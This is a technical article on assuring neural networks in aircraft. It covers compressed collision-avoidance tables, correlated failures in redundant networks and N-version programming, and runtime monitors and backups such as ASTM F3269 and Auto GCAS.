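| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Size of a 4 GiB ACAS X table, relative to the total | About 860 times | About 18 times |

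Both systems would fit in a current flight management computer with 512 megabytes of memory. Computing an answer took less than 50 microseconds on average on a desktop processor, and ACAS X needs only one answer per second.

The savings in the last row are smaller than they look because the 4 GiB table belongs to the full ACAS X, not the simplified systems. The Safety Nets are about eight times smaller than the tables Julian and Kochenderfer reported for HorizontalCAS, and five to six times smaller than those they reported for VerticalCAS.

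Even this comparison favours the Safety Nets, since the tables hold a score for every advisory and the Safety Nets return only the winning one. A list of winning advisories, at one byte per grid point, would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than the corresponding Safety Net in each case. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format for the corrections would shrink the VerticalCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, making it smaller than the list. The HorizontalCAS networks are larger than the list even without their corrections.

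The study therefore shows that the method can remove every disagreement between a network and a table, but it makes a weak case for using a network to save memory. A full-scale version could strengthen or weaken that case. Christensen and colleagues say it would be considerably larger, because real ACAS X has to cover many speeds and they fixed both aircraft at 200 feet per second. It would also need the scores they discarded to handle uncertain positions and several intruders as ACAS X does.

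### Between the grid points

Real aircraft are almost never exactly on a grid point. In the toy example, an intruder might be 5.4 kilometres away. The DLR system rounds each input to the nearest grid point, so it would use the answer for 5 kilometres and order a turn. The network never receives 5.4, so its answer for that distance doesn't matter.

This makes the system's behaviour predictable everywhere, but the advisory for the nearest grid point may not be the best one for the actual position. The HorizontalCAS grid has a point every 9 degrees around the aircraft, so at a distance of 11,000 feet, an intruder can be about 860 feet to the side of the nearest point. That is more than the 500 feet that define a near-collision. For positions between points, ACAS X blends the scores of the surrounding entries.

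Christensen and colleagues also describe an earlier Safety Net, from 2021, whose developers checked continuous regions. They divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network's advisories agreed with the table throughout each box. They added any box that failed to the list of corrections. The resulting guarantee covers positions between grid points without rounding them first. However, it depends on a verifier, which may have rounding problems, and the study covered only aircraft at the same height flying at two fixed speeds.

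Engineers could use both a grid check and a closed-loop proof, because they check different properties. A Safety Net that rounds its inputs has a finite number of possible outputs, much like the system that Bak and Tran analysed. Their method could test whether following those outputs keeps the aircraft apart.

### The single points that remain

With a complete list of corrections, the network's compression error is no longer a single point of failure. Engineers know every grid point where the network is wrong, and a wrong answer from the network reaches the pilot only if the list or the software that reads it also fails. Engineers can develop that software by the usual methods and protect the list against corruption like any other stored data.

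The system can still fail for reasons unrelated to the network. If the original table contains bad advice, the Safety Net will reproduce it. In the toy example, a fast intruder might require a turn at 6 kilometres, but both the table and the Safety Net would return "none".

The sensors are another possible single point of failure. If they place the intruder on the wrong side, the system looks up the correct answer for that false position, much as MCAS responded correctly to a false angle of attack. Checking every entry in the table can't detect this error.

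Engineers also have to trust the models used to build and test the table. They estimate how often ACAS X will fail by simulating encounters from a statistical model of how aircraft behave near each other. Katz and colleagues describe models based on nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States. For new types of aircraft, there may be too little data, and developers then have to rely on expert judgment. Air taxis could therefore have kinds of encounters that are rare or missing in the simulations.

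### Why this does not work for cameras

A Safety Net needs a complete table of right answers, and no such table exists for camera images. Even the small runway alignment network has too many possible input images to list. Engineers also have no formula for the right answer to an arbitrary image. They know the answers only for simulated images and for photographs taken at measured positions.

Storing corrections for known mistakes would not help much with camera images either. The entry for 5 kilometres is useful because many future encounters will round to it. But a camera will almost never take the same photograph twice, so the software would almost never find a match. Rounding to the most similar stored image would be risky, because two photographs can differ in only a few pixels and still need different answers, for example when only one shows a distant vehicle on the runway.

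## Can several networks back each other up?

Engineers cannot list and correct a vision network's mistakes in advance, but they can run several networks and compare their answers, as in the runway system with three cameras. How much this helps depends on how often the networks are wrong at the same time. Software engineers faced the same question about conventional programs in the 1980s, when Airbus was building the A320 with four different software packages.

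### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the versions vote on each answer. The predicted gain in reliability depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

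Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar reflections whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran a million more. It failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

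Most of the programs, 23 in all, gave the right answer in more than 99.9 percent of tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, looked for an angle of zero and forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. The shared faults also appeared at both universities, so a common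 teacher does not explain them.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The two had originally concluded only that a system of several versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience.

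### Why isolated programmers make the same mistakes

An explanation already existed. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave each input a difficulty θ, which is the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. The average of θ over all inputs is *p*, the chance that one program fails. Two separately written programs both fail on a given input with probability θ², so over all inputs

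P(both fail) = average of θ² = *p*² + variance of θ.

If the failures were independent, the probability of both occurring would be only *p*². The extra term disappears only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely, and having the programmers work separately doesn't remove it.

For example, suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, a tenth of programs fail on each hard input, and none fail on other inputs. Each program then fails with probability 10⁻³ × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴. Two programs both fail with probability 10⁻³ × 0.1², or 10⁻⁵, which is a thousand times the 10⁻⁸ we would expect if their failures were independent.

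Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they tried several invented distributions. In one, where an average program failed on two inputs in 10,000, a voting system needed 17 versions to bring its failure probability below 10⁻⁹, while the formula that assumes independent failures gave five. Five versions reduced failures about a hundredfold compared with a single program. But on any input where more than half of all programs fail, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

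This formula also applies to networks, where θ is the proportion of all the networks developers might train that would get a particular image wrong. A dark runway photograph that has lost most of its detail will have a high θ, and using more networks will not lower it.

### Voting still helps

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They tried 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

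Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with a predicted 115. The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake persisted when the language or the agent changed.

The researchers then formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Of the groups, 68 percent never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs.

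This is a real gain, but much of it comes from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and contributed more than half of the average of 387 failures. Without that program, the average would be about 173. Voting worked very well against a single bad program but much less well against a mistake that several programs shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

### Three networks and a vote

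Imagine three networks on an aircraft, with a voter that gives the right answer as long as two of them do. Each network fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴ in an hour. If they fail independently, any of three pairs can defeat the voter, so the chance of a system failure is about

3 × (10⁻⁴)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸.

That is over 3,000 times better than one network, though still 30 times worse than the 10⁻⁹ target.

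Now suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three networks. The shared part alone is

0.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵,

and the three networks together are only about ten times better than one. A fourth and fifth network would barely change this, because the shared failures would affect them too.

To find out how much sharing the target allows, let *q* be the failure probability of each network and β the fraction of failures that all three share. Leaving out a tiny correction for counting shared failures twice, the system meets the target if

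β*q* + 3*q*² ≤ 10⁻⁹, or β ≤ 10⁻⁹/*q* − 3*q*.

| Each network fails, per hour | System failure with nothing shared | Largest shared fraction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | None: the target is already out of reach |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 1 failure in 14,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹² | About 1 failure in 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | About 1 failure in 100 |

Nobody can yet measure a fraction this small. To check whether fewer than one failure in 14,000 is shared, engineers would have to collect well over 14,000 failures. A network that fails once in 100,000 hours would take about 1.4 billion hours to produce even 14,000.

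*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) reaches the same conclusion from the correlation ρ between two networks' errors, where 0 means no link and 1 means that they always fail together. For rare failures,

P(both fail) ≈ ρ*q* + *q*².

The second term makes redundancy attractive, but it matters only if ρ is about as small as *q*. Even a correlation of 0.01 limits the benefit of a second network to a factor of 100. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli had similarly argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence between conventional programs at the level of reliability that life-critical systems need.

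### How much do networks' mistakes overlap?

Researchers can measure how often networks share their more common mistakes. Identical copies share all of them if they receive the same image and do the arithmetic in the same way. Rerunning a model whose answers can vary may not help much either. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six large vision-language models three times each on path-following puzzles, and each model mostly failed on the same images every time. When two runs of a model both failed, they gave the same wrong answer in 42 to 74 percent of cases.

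The 2021 redundancy study compared pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or everyday objects. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74. Changing the architecture (the number and arrangement of layers) or the method of choosing the random starting weights made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate images reduced the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66 but made them slightly less accurate. For the letters, this means a network shared about 74 percent of its partner's errors when both trained on the same images, and about 62 percent when they trained on separate images.

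The errors overlapped most where the networks were most confident. Among the most confident eighth of answers, the correlation was 0.99 or 1 in every comparison. Some of these cases may be test images with wrong labels, which would make two correct networks appear to fail together. If they are real errors, neither the other network nor a confidence score would flag them.

The researchers also tried to train networks not to repeat each other's errors. A mild penalty for repeating them reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy on the letters fell from 91 percent to about 72. It is easier for two networks to make different mistakes if they make more mistakes overall. Another penalty, aimed directly at the correlation, made it negative but improved combined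 accuracy only slightly.

Architecture mattered more in a simulated driving test. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured the share of detections that every channel got wrong, counting both missed objects and false alarms:

| Channels | Wrong in every channel |
|---|---|
| One detector, one camera | 19.4% |
| The same detector on five cameras | 9.7% |
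| Five different detectors on one camera | 4.4% |

Combining detectors with similar architectures helped less. Two YOLO detectors were both wrong on 15.6 percent of detections, compared with 7.1 percent for two unrelated detectors, FCOS and SSD. This way of counting somewhat exaggerates the improvement from adding detectors, because each new one adds its own false alarms to the total, and the others are counted as correct when they don't repeat them.

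Different architectures don't always help this much. In *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), ten models classified types of land in images that record many wavelengths of light. In one run, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, almost all in two of the land classes. These pixels are hard inputs of the kind Eckhardt and Lee described.

### Do better networks share more mistakes?

In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, the average overlap between two models' errors was 0.47, and 0.54 among the four most accurate models. Language models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

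This may be because better training removes the mistakes peculiar to each network and leaves those caused by hard inputs or missing data. If this also holds for aircraft vision, β may rise as *q* falls. Making each network ten times more reliable would then make the whole system less than ten times more reliable.

How strongly models' errors correlate also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between forecasts by models from three developers. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found lower correlations, 0.38 to 0.65, between five models solving everyday calculations. These numbers do not carry over to finding a runway, which is a very different task, but they are a reason not to assume that two networks fail independently just because different companies built them.

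### Choosing a voting rule

Voting may discard a correct answer that one of the networks gives. Nagao and Machida tried accepting an object if any detector reported it, if at least half did, or if all did. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the original detector scored 0.52. When at least half had to agree, four different detectors scored 0.61, but five scored only 0.56. Requiring all five to agree lowered the score to 0.41.

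With one detector on five cameras, voting lowered the score under every rule, to 0.31 under the strictest. The outer cameras had a different view of some objects, and the test scored every camera against what the central one could see. Engineers would have to correct for each camera's position before combining the votes, as they would on the runway system.

If one network's report is enough to abort a landing, the system is less likely to miss a vehicle on the runway, but a false alarm from any network can cause an unnecessary abort. If all the networks must agree, there are fewer false alarms, but one network that misses the vehicle can prevent a necessary abort. Adding networks makes both problems worse, unless the engineers require more than one network, but not all of them, to agree.

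### Different sensors and different tasks

Two networks that use the same camera can't recover information the camera never recorded. The redundancy study therefore also gave five networks different views of three-dimensional digits. Their errors had an average correlation of only about 0.25, even without a penalty for repeating each other's mistakes. The comparison with the earlier figures is rough because this task was harder, and each network was right only 70 to 82 percent of the time.

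This result seems to conflict with the driving test, in which changing the detector helped more than adding cameras. Adding cameras probably helped less because the five cameras were at most 1.2 metres apart and recorded nearly the same scene. A second camera helps when it records something the first one missed, and a camera placed slightly to the side often does not.

Different types of sensor should help more, since fog or low sun affects a camera much more than a radar. But a radar that detects a vehicle may not see painted runway markings, so it may back up the camera only for detecting vehicles. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors. It also notes that a car may still have working perception overall while being nearly blind in one direction.

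Some faults affect all the sensors at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that calibration errors can put camera, lidar and radar measurements in the wrong places relative to each other, while every sensor appears to be working. Software can also freeze or delay the data before the system combines it. If all the measurements arrive half a second late, an aircraft rolling at 50 metres per second is 25 metres further along the runway than the measurements indicate, and a vote among the sensors will not reveal the delay.

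Networks can also have different tasks. For the Smart Eye landing aid, Forsberg and colleagues suggest using one network to find runway lights, mainly with a low-light sensor, and another to find surfaces and markings, mainly with infrared. Either set of features is enough for the pilot to continue the descent. If one network fails in unfamiliar weather, the other may still work, and the two are less likely to make the same mistake. Forsberg and colleagues have not tested whether this arrangement works.

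### Disturbances that fool several networks

Researchers have often found that an image altered to fool one network also fools others trained for the same task, even if their architectures differ. An attacker may therefore be able to develop an attack on a similar network without access to the one on the aircraft. How often this works depends on the networks and the type of attack, so engineers would have to test the combination they plan to use.

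Faults can have the same effect without an attacker. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) discusses DeepXplore, a tool that looks for errors by finding inputs on which several networks disagree. If a faulty sensor makes all the networks give the same wrong answer, the tool will miss the error, and so will a voter on an aircraft. The review found no method in the literature for identifying such common-cause failures in neural control software.

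### Which difference helps most?

No single study has compared all these arrangements, and none has measured error rates as low as aviation requires. Separate training images helped more than a new architecture in the small classifiers, but new architectures helped more than extra cameras in the driving test. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that no single design choice explained why different networks learn the same features, but it did not study their errors.

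The case is strongest for a backup that uses a different source of information, and ideally a different method of processing it. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found that two image-recognition networks of the same type had highly correlated errors, but that their errors correlated only weakly with those of simpler kinds of model trained on the same images. People differ from vision models even more, but the two still tend to make errors on the same images. In *LAION-C* (2025), the agreement between their errors was 0.15 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance.

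| Arrangement | What it can catch | What can still defeat every channel |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | A failed computer or a flipped bit | Any mistake the network has learned |
| Differently trained networks, one sensor | Some mistakes peculiar to one network | A blinded camera, hard images, gaps in shared training data |
| Networks on different sensors | Many failures of one type of sensor | Calibration and timing faults, wrong labels used to train both, objects that only one sensor can detect |
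| A network and a conventional method | Many mistakes that come from training | A shared sensor, a shared wrong assumption, situations the conventional method does not cover |

The Smart Eye's comparison with a stored runway map belongs in the last row. The map is not trained, so a gap in the networks' training data cannot corrupt it too. However, the design needs the aircraft's position to calculate where the detected lights are, so a wrong position could make correct detections appear false.

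### One update for the whole fleet

If an airline installs the same three networks in 1,000 aircraft, each aircraft has redundancy, but all of them have the same weaknesses. Li and colleagues, who work for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, worry about this kind of accumulated risk. They describe several hospitals whose models, trained on similar public data, prescribe wrong doses at the same time, and they see the same danger in self-driving cars.

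Suppose an update makes the networks fail together on one landing in 100,000. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each making five landings a day, would have such a failure about every 20 days. An airline could first try the update on 20 aircraft for a month. That trial would be good at finding frequent errors, but with only 3,000 landings, it would have about a 3 percent chance of revealing this failure.

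The failures may also come close together. If airports across a country adopted a new type of runway light that the networks misread, many aircraft could fail on the same day, before anyone had time to ground the fleet. Airlines could run different networks on different aircraft, so that one mistake would be less likely to affect the whole fleet. This wouldn't make the average flight safer, and developers would have to test and approve each version.

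Updates can also gradually make the networks inside each aircraft more alike. Testing and debugging conventional programs makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions, a trade-off that *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines. Networks could have the same problem if developers collect every failure from the fleet and retrain all three networks on the same new images. Each network would probably improve, but it might lose some of the differences that made it useful as a backup.

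## Can a conventional monitor or backup contain the network?

Several networks can make the same mistake because they learned from similar data. Engineers can instead use one network and have conventional software override it when necessary. In this arrangement, called runtime assurance, a trusted monitor checks a less trusted function and switches to a trusted backup if danger develops. Engineers then have to show that the monitor will detect every dangerous mistake in time and that the backup can keep the system safe, but they don't have to show that the network is always right.

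### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and others proposed in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade running control systems. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha applied it to aerospace and described it as using simplicity to control complexity. A sophisticated controller controls the aircraft as long as the aircraft stays in a condition from which a simple, well-tested controller could recover. *Using simplicity to control complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a new primary controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

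New controllers still cause crashes. In April 2026, a YFQ-42, a prototype uncrewed combat aircraft, crashed because of a fault in its newly designed, high-performance autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026).

The standards body ASTM turned the idea into a recommended practice for unmanned aircraft in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. It calls the less trusted function the complex function and surrounds it with four trusted parts:

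- The input manager checks data before the other trusted parts use it. It might reject a compass heading of 400 degrees, or compare independent measurements to see whether they are consistent.
- The safety monitor compares the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both with a threshold.
- The switch passes on exactly one source of commands, which the monitor chooses.
- The recovery function is the backup. It uses only checked data and keeps the aircraft within safe limits.

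The monitor may later return control to the complex function. The threshold for switching to the backup has to be stricter than the safe limit, because the backup needs time to work. If the aircraft crosses the safe limit, the arrangement has failed, even if the backup is in control by then.

The aircraft is also protected only in conditions where some monitor can detect the problem and some backup can handle it, a limit ASTM calls coverage. If an air taxi's monitor works only in daylight and its backup can fly for only two minutes, the network may fly the aircraft only by day and within two minutes of a landing site. To extend these limits, engineers have to build another monitor or backup.

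Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies this standard to learned components. A network may still behave unexpectedly, but the surrounding parts are supposed to keep that behavior from affecting safety.

### When the monitor has to act

Suppose a network puts an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second into a 30-degree dive. The backup must level the aircraft at least 50 metres above flat ground.

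The aircraft descends at 200 × sin 30°, or 100 metres per second. If detection and switching take half a second and the pull-up takes another second to build, the aircraft loses 150 metres before it begins to recover.

It then follows a curve whose tightness depends on the load factor *n*. For a pull-up at constant speed, a slightly cautious estimate of the curve's radius is *V*²/((*n* − 1)*g*). At 5 g, the radius is about 1,019 metres and the aircraft loses another 137 metres. The lowest height at which the monitor can act is therefore

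*h* = *Vt* sin γ + *V*²(1 − cos γ)/((*n* − 1)*g*) + margin = 150 + 137 + 50 = 337 metres,

where *t* is the total delay and γ the dive angle. Without a recovery, the aircraft would hit the ground 3.4 seconds after passing this height.

The table shows how the threshold changes for an aircraft limited to 2.5 g, such as the A320, and for a pilot who takes three seconds to react instead of the automatic system's half second.

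| Recovery | Lost to delay | Lost in pull-up | Margin | Act by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, 5 g | 150 m | 137 m | 50 m | 337 m |
| Automatic, 2.5 g | 150 m | 364 m | 50 m | 564 m |
| Pilot, 5 g | 400 m | 137 m | 50 m | 587 m |
| Pilot, 2.5 g | 400 m | 364 m | 50 m | 814 m |

The monitor has to keep recalculating the threshold. At 250 metres per second, the first case already requires 451 metres.

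### Ground collision avoidance on fighters

The best flight evidence for runtime assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). If a fighter is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, pulls up and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground.

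In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. This is good evidence, but a system that failed on average once in 560 pull-ups would still have a 5 percent chance of making 1,670 in a row without a failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014.

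The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by December 2026, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, cited in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and so has an interest in its reputation, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a similar count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 percent of deaths from ground collisions. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026) reports that the US Navy also plans to install it.

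Auto GCAS contains no neural network, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out. The pilot is the complex function, and conventional software is the monitor. But the monitor only has to determine whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, whatever the reason, and ASTM notes that the same arrangement can monitor an autonomous guidance system. Auto GCAS's saves are therefore fairly strong evidence that conventional software could stop a network from flying into terrain, provided the software has data on the aircraft's position and the height of the ground.

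Monitors that keep pilots from flying into the ground are weaker evidence that a monitor could hold a network to the billion-hour target. Pilots rarely make this mistake, and a monitor that misses 2 percent of those cases still prevents most of the deaths. But if a network made a fatal mistake once in 100,000 hours, the same monitor would leave a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 200 times the limit of 10⁻⁹.

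### Adding a monitor or a backup

Fenn and colleagues examine what happens when a network takes the place of the complex function in four common aircraft designs.

| Design | Main protection | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | None | The network meets every safety requirement of the function |
| Network and monitor | Against wrong output | The monitor recognises wrong output, and the aircraft can do without the function |
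| Network and backup | Against loss of output | The network recognises its own failure, and the backup is good enough |
| Network, monitor and backup | Against both | The monitor recognises failures, and switching to the backup is safe |

The third design suits conventional equipment that can report a fault, but it works poorly for a network because a network's wrong answers usually look ordinary. Fenn and colleagues therefore concentrate on the last design, which includes runtime assurance.

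For conventional software, this design follows the usual split, with the monitor and backup at level A and the complex function at level C. The monitor and backup can be simpler than the complex function, so meeting level A takes less work. EASA does not currently accept this lower level for learned components.

Fenn and colleagues set out the conditions a network would have to meet. Its developers must achieve at least level C, and they may not take credit for the same protection twice, for example once for the aircraft and again for a computer inside it. The monitor must correctly detect all of the network's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and no failure of the network may disable it.

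Engineers may be able to meet the last condition by keeping the monitor separate, for instance on its own processor. In 2023, Fenn and colleagues were unsure whether anyone could meet the other two.

The separation between monitor and network is also easy to lose. If a monitor in the runway alignment system checked the simplified images that the network receives, an error in the software that simplifies them could corrupt the input to both. That software would then need the same level of assurance as the monitor, or the monitor would need to use the raw images.

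### Keeping a controller within limits

A network is easiest to monitor when it issues commands, because engineers can calculate what the aircraft will do next. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hypothetical formation-flying test described earlier.

Checking only the current distance would not be enough. Suppose the aircraft must stay at least 150 metres apart, the gap is closing at 30 metres per second, and the following aircraft can reduce that closing speed by 3 metres per second every second. The gap will shrink by another 30²/(2 × 3), or 150 metres, before it stops closing, so the following aircraft must start slowing by the time the gap is 300 metres. At 200 metres it would still meet the separation limit but could no longer avoid breaking it.

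Hobbs and colleagues propose a filter that calculates which commands will keep the aircraft safe and sends the one closest to the network's command. If the network orders the aircraft to speed up when it must slow by at least 1 metre per second every second, the filter orders it to slow at exactly that rate. This disturbs the flight less than a sudden switch to an emergency manoeuvre. But the calculation relies on a model of how the aircraft responds to commands, so the filter might permit an unsafe command if damage changes that response.

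Hobbs and colleagues looked for hazards in every command and piece of feedback, including those from equipment that had not failed. A command can be dangerous if it is given in the wrong situation, too early or too late, or for too long or too short a time, and failing to give a command can be dangerous too. A collision filter, for example, could turn the aircraft away from its neighbour but into another aircraft's path, or give control back to the network too soon.

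The test would also rely on the aircraft's own safety trips, which switch off both the network and the filter if the aircraft leaves a reduced flight envelope. This leaves a safety pilot room to recover the aircraft. The analysis helps designers find missing requirements, but it does not estimate how often these layers would fail.

There is still little flight evidence with a real network. The limiter on NASA's F-15 performed well in simulated hardovers, and the X-62A's limiter passed its flight tests with a human giving the commands. In November 2026 Saab announced that one of its AI agents had controlled a Gripen E fighter in simulated long-range combat. Kolibowski (2026), in *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E*, reports that safety was part of the development from the start, but does not describe a monitor.

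### The obstacle that nobody reports

Monitoring a perception network is much harder. A simple check can catch some errors. If an aircraft rolling at 50 metres per second appears to jump 10 metres sideways in a twentieth of a second, the position estimate must be wrong. But the check will miss an estimate that is 10 metres off from the start or drifts slowly.

If a network fails to detect a lorry on the runway, it may report no obstacles, which is also the correct output for an empty runway. A monitor cannot distinguish the two cases without other information about the runway.

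Fenn and colleagues describe a proposal for cars in which software enlarges each box a network draws around an object, by enough to make up for the inaccuracies found during training. This can protect against a badly placed box, but it can't help when the network misses an object, because there is no box to enlarge.

The kinds of mistakes that are dangerous also change during a landing. Forsberg and colleagues explain that a landing aid must not mistake a motorway for a runway during the approach. Near the ground, missing an obstacle matters more than misnaming it, so calling a fire engine a car is harmless if the aircraft avoids it. They suggest several monitors, each for a different kind of error, but expect these to be extremely difficult to implement in practice. They think only the most valuable uses of networks would justify the effort.

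A separate sensor could detect the lorry independently, but critics quoted by Fenn and colleagues expect the main system to have better sensors and more computing power than its monitor. A cheap radar might detect the lorry but miss a suitcase. To give the monitor equally good perception, engineers may have to build a second vision system, possibly with another network in it.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

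A monitor can also check whether an image resembles the training data and, if it doesn't, reject the network's answer without knowing the right one. But many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, as Fenn and colleagues note, so they bring back much of the original problem. This kind of detector would also miss any mistakes the network makes on images that look familiar.

Developers could instead use the network's own uncertainty estimates as a warning. But according to *GURU* (2026), these estimates get worse when conditions differ from those in training, which is when an independent check matters most.

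Sharifi and colleagues use a network as a monitor to forecast how far a taxiing aircraft will be from the centre line over the next few moments. The monitor uses the vision network's recent outputs and the conditions, and acts on the pessimistic end of its forecast. They found this kind of forecasting effective in simulation. However, the monitor also needs the aircraft's recent true distance from the line, which they calculate from satellite positions, so jamming the satellite signals would weaken the monitor too.

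A detector can fail by missing a mistake or by raising a false alarm, and both add risk. Let *q* be the chance that the network makes a fatal mistake during a one-hour flight, *m* the share of those mistakes the detector misses, *f* the chance of a false alarm during the flight, and *b* the chance that the backup crashes the aircraft after taking over. The total risk is about

*qm* + (*q* + *f*)*b*.

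The table uses invented figures, with *q* at 10⁻⁵ and *b* at 10⁻⁶.

| Mistakes caught | Flights with a false alarm | Risk from missed mistakes | Risk from the backup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 99.99% | 1 in 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 99.995% | 1 in 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Only the last detector meets the 10⁻⁹ target. In the second row, false alarms cause most of the risk, because they repeatedly switch the aircraft to an imperfect backup. The detector in the first row would also raise more than 1,000 false alarms for every real one.

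The requirement in the last row is severe. To be 95 percent confident that a detector misses no more than one mistake in 20,000, engineers would have to test it on about 60,000 of the network's fatal mistakes, and it would have to catch every one. Flights would produce these mistakes far too slowly, so engineers would have to create them artificially and argue that they resemble the real ones.

### Nuisance switching and weak backups

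Designers can reduce missed detections by making the monitor more cautious, but it will then intervene more often when nothing is wrong. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* explains that Auto GCAS avoids this by acting only after a human pilot would have pulled up. That works because the software reacts quickly and the manoeuvre is violent. An air taxi carrying passengers can't pull up at 5 g, so its monitor would have to act earlier and interrupt more flights.

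The system can also switch back and forth between the network and the backup, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the network steers towards a building, the backup turns away, and the monitor immediately returns control to the network. The network may then steer towards the building again. ASTM advises designers to prevent frequent switching and requires them to prevent harmful jolts when control is transferred. One solution is to keep the backup in control until the aircraft is well clear or has landed.

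The backup then has to be good enough for the rest of the flight, though sometimes it only needs to end the flight. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone project at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, in which the safety system terminates the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it never flies over populated places. Losing the drone is acceptable because nobody is on board, but the same backup would kill the passengers of an air taxi.

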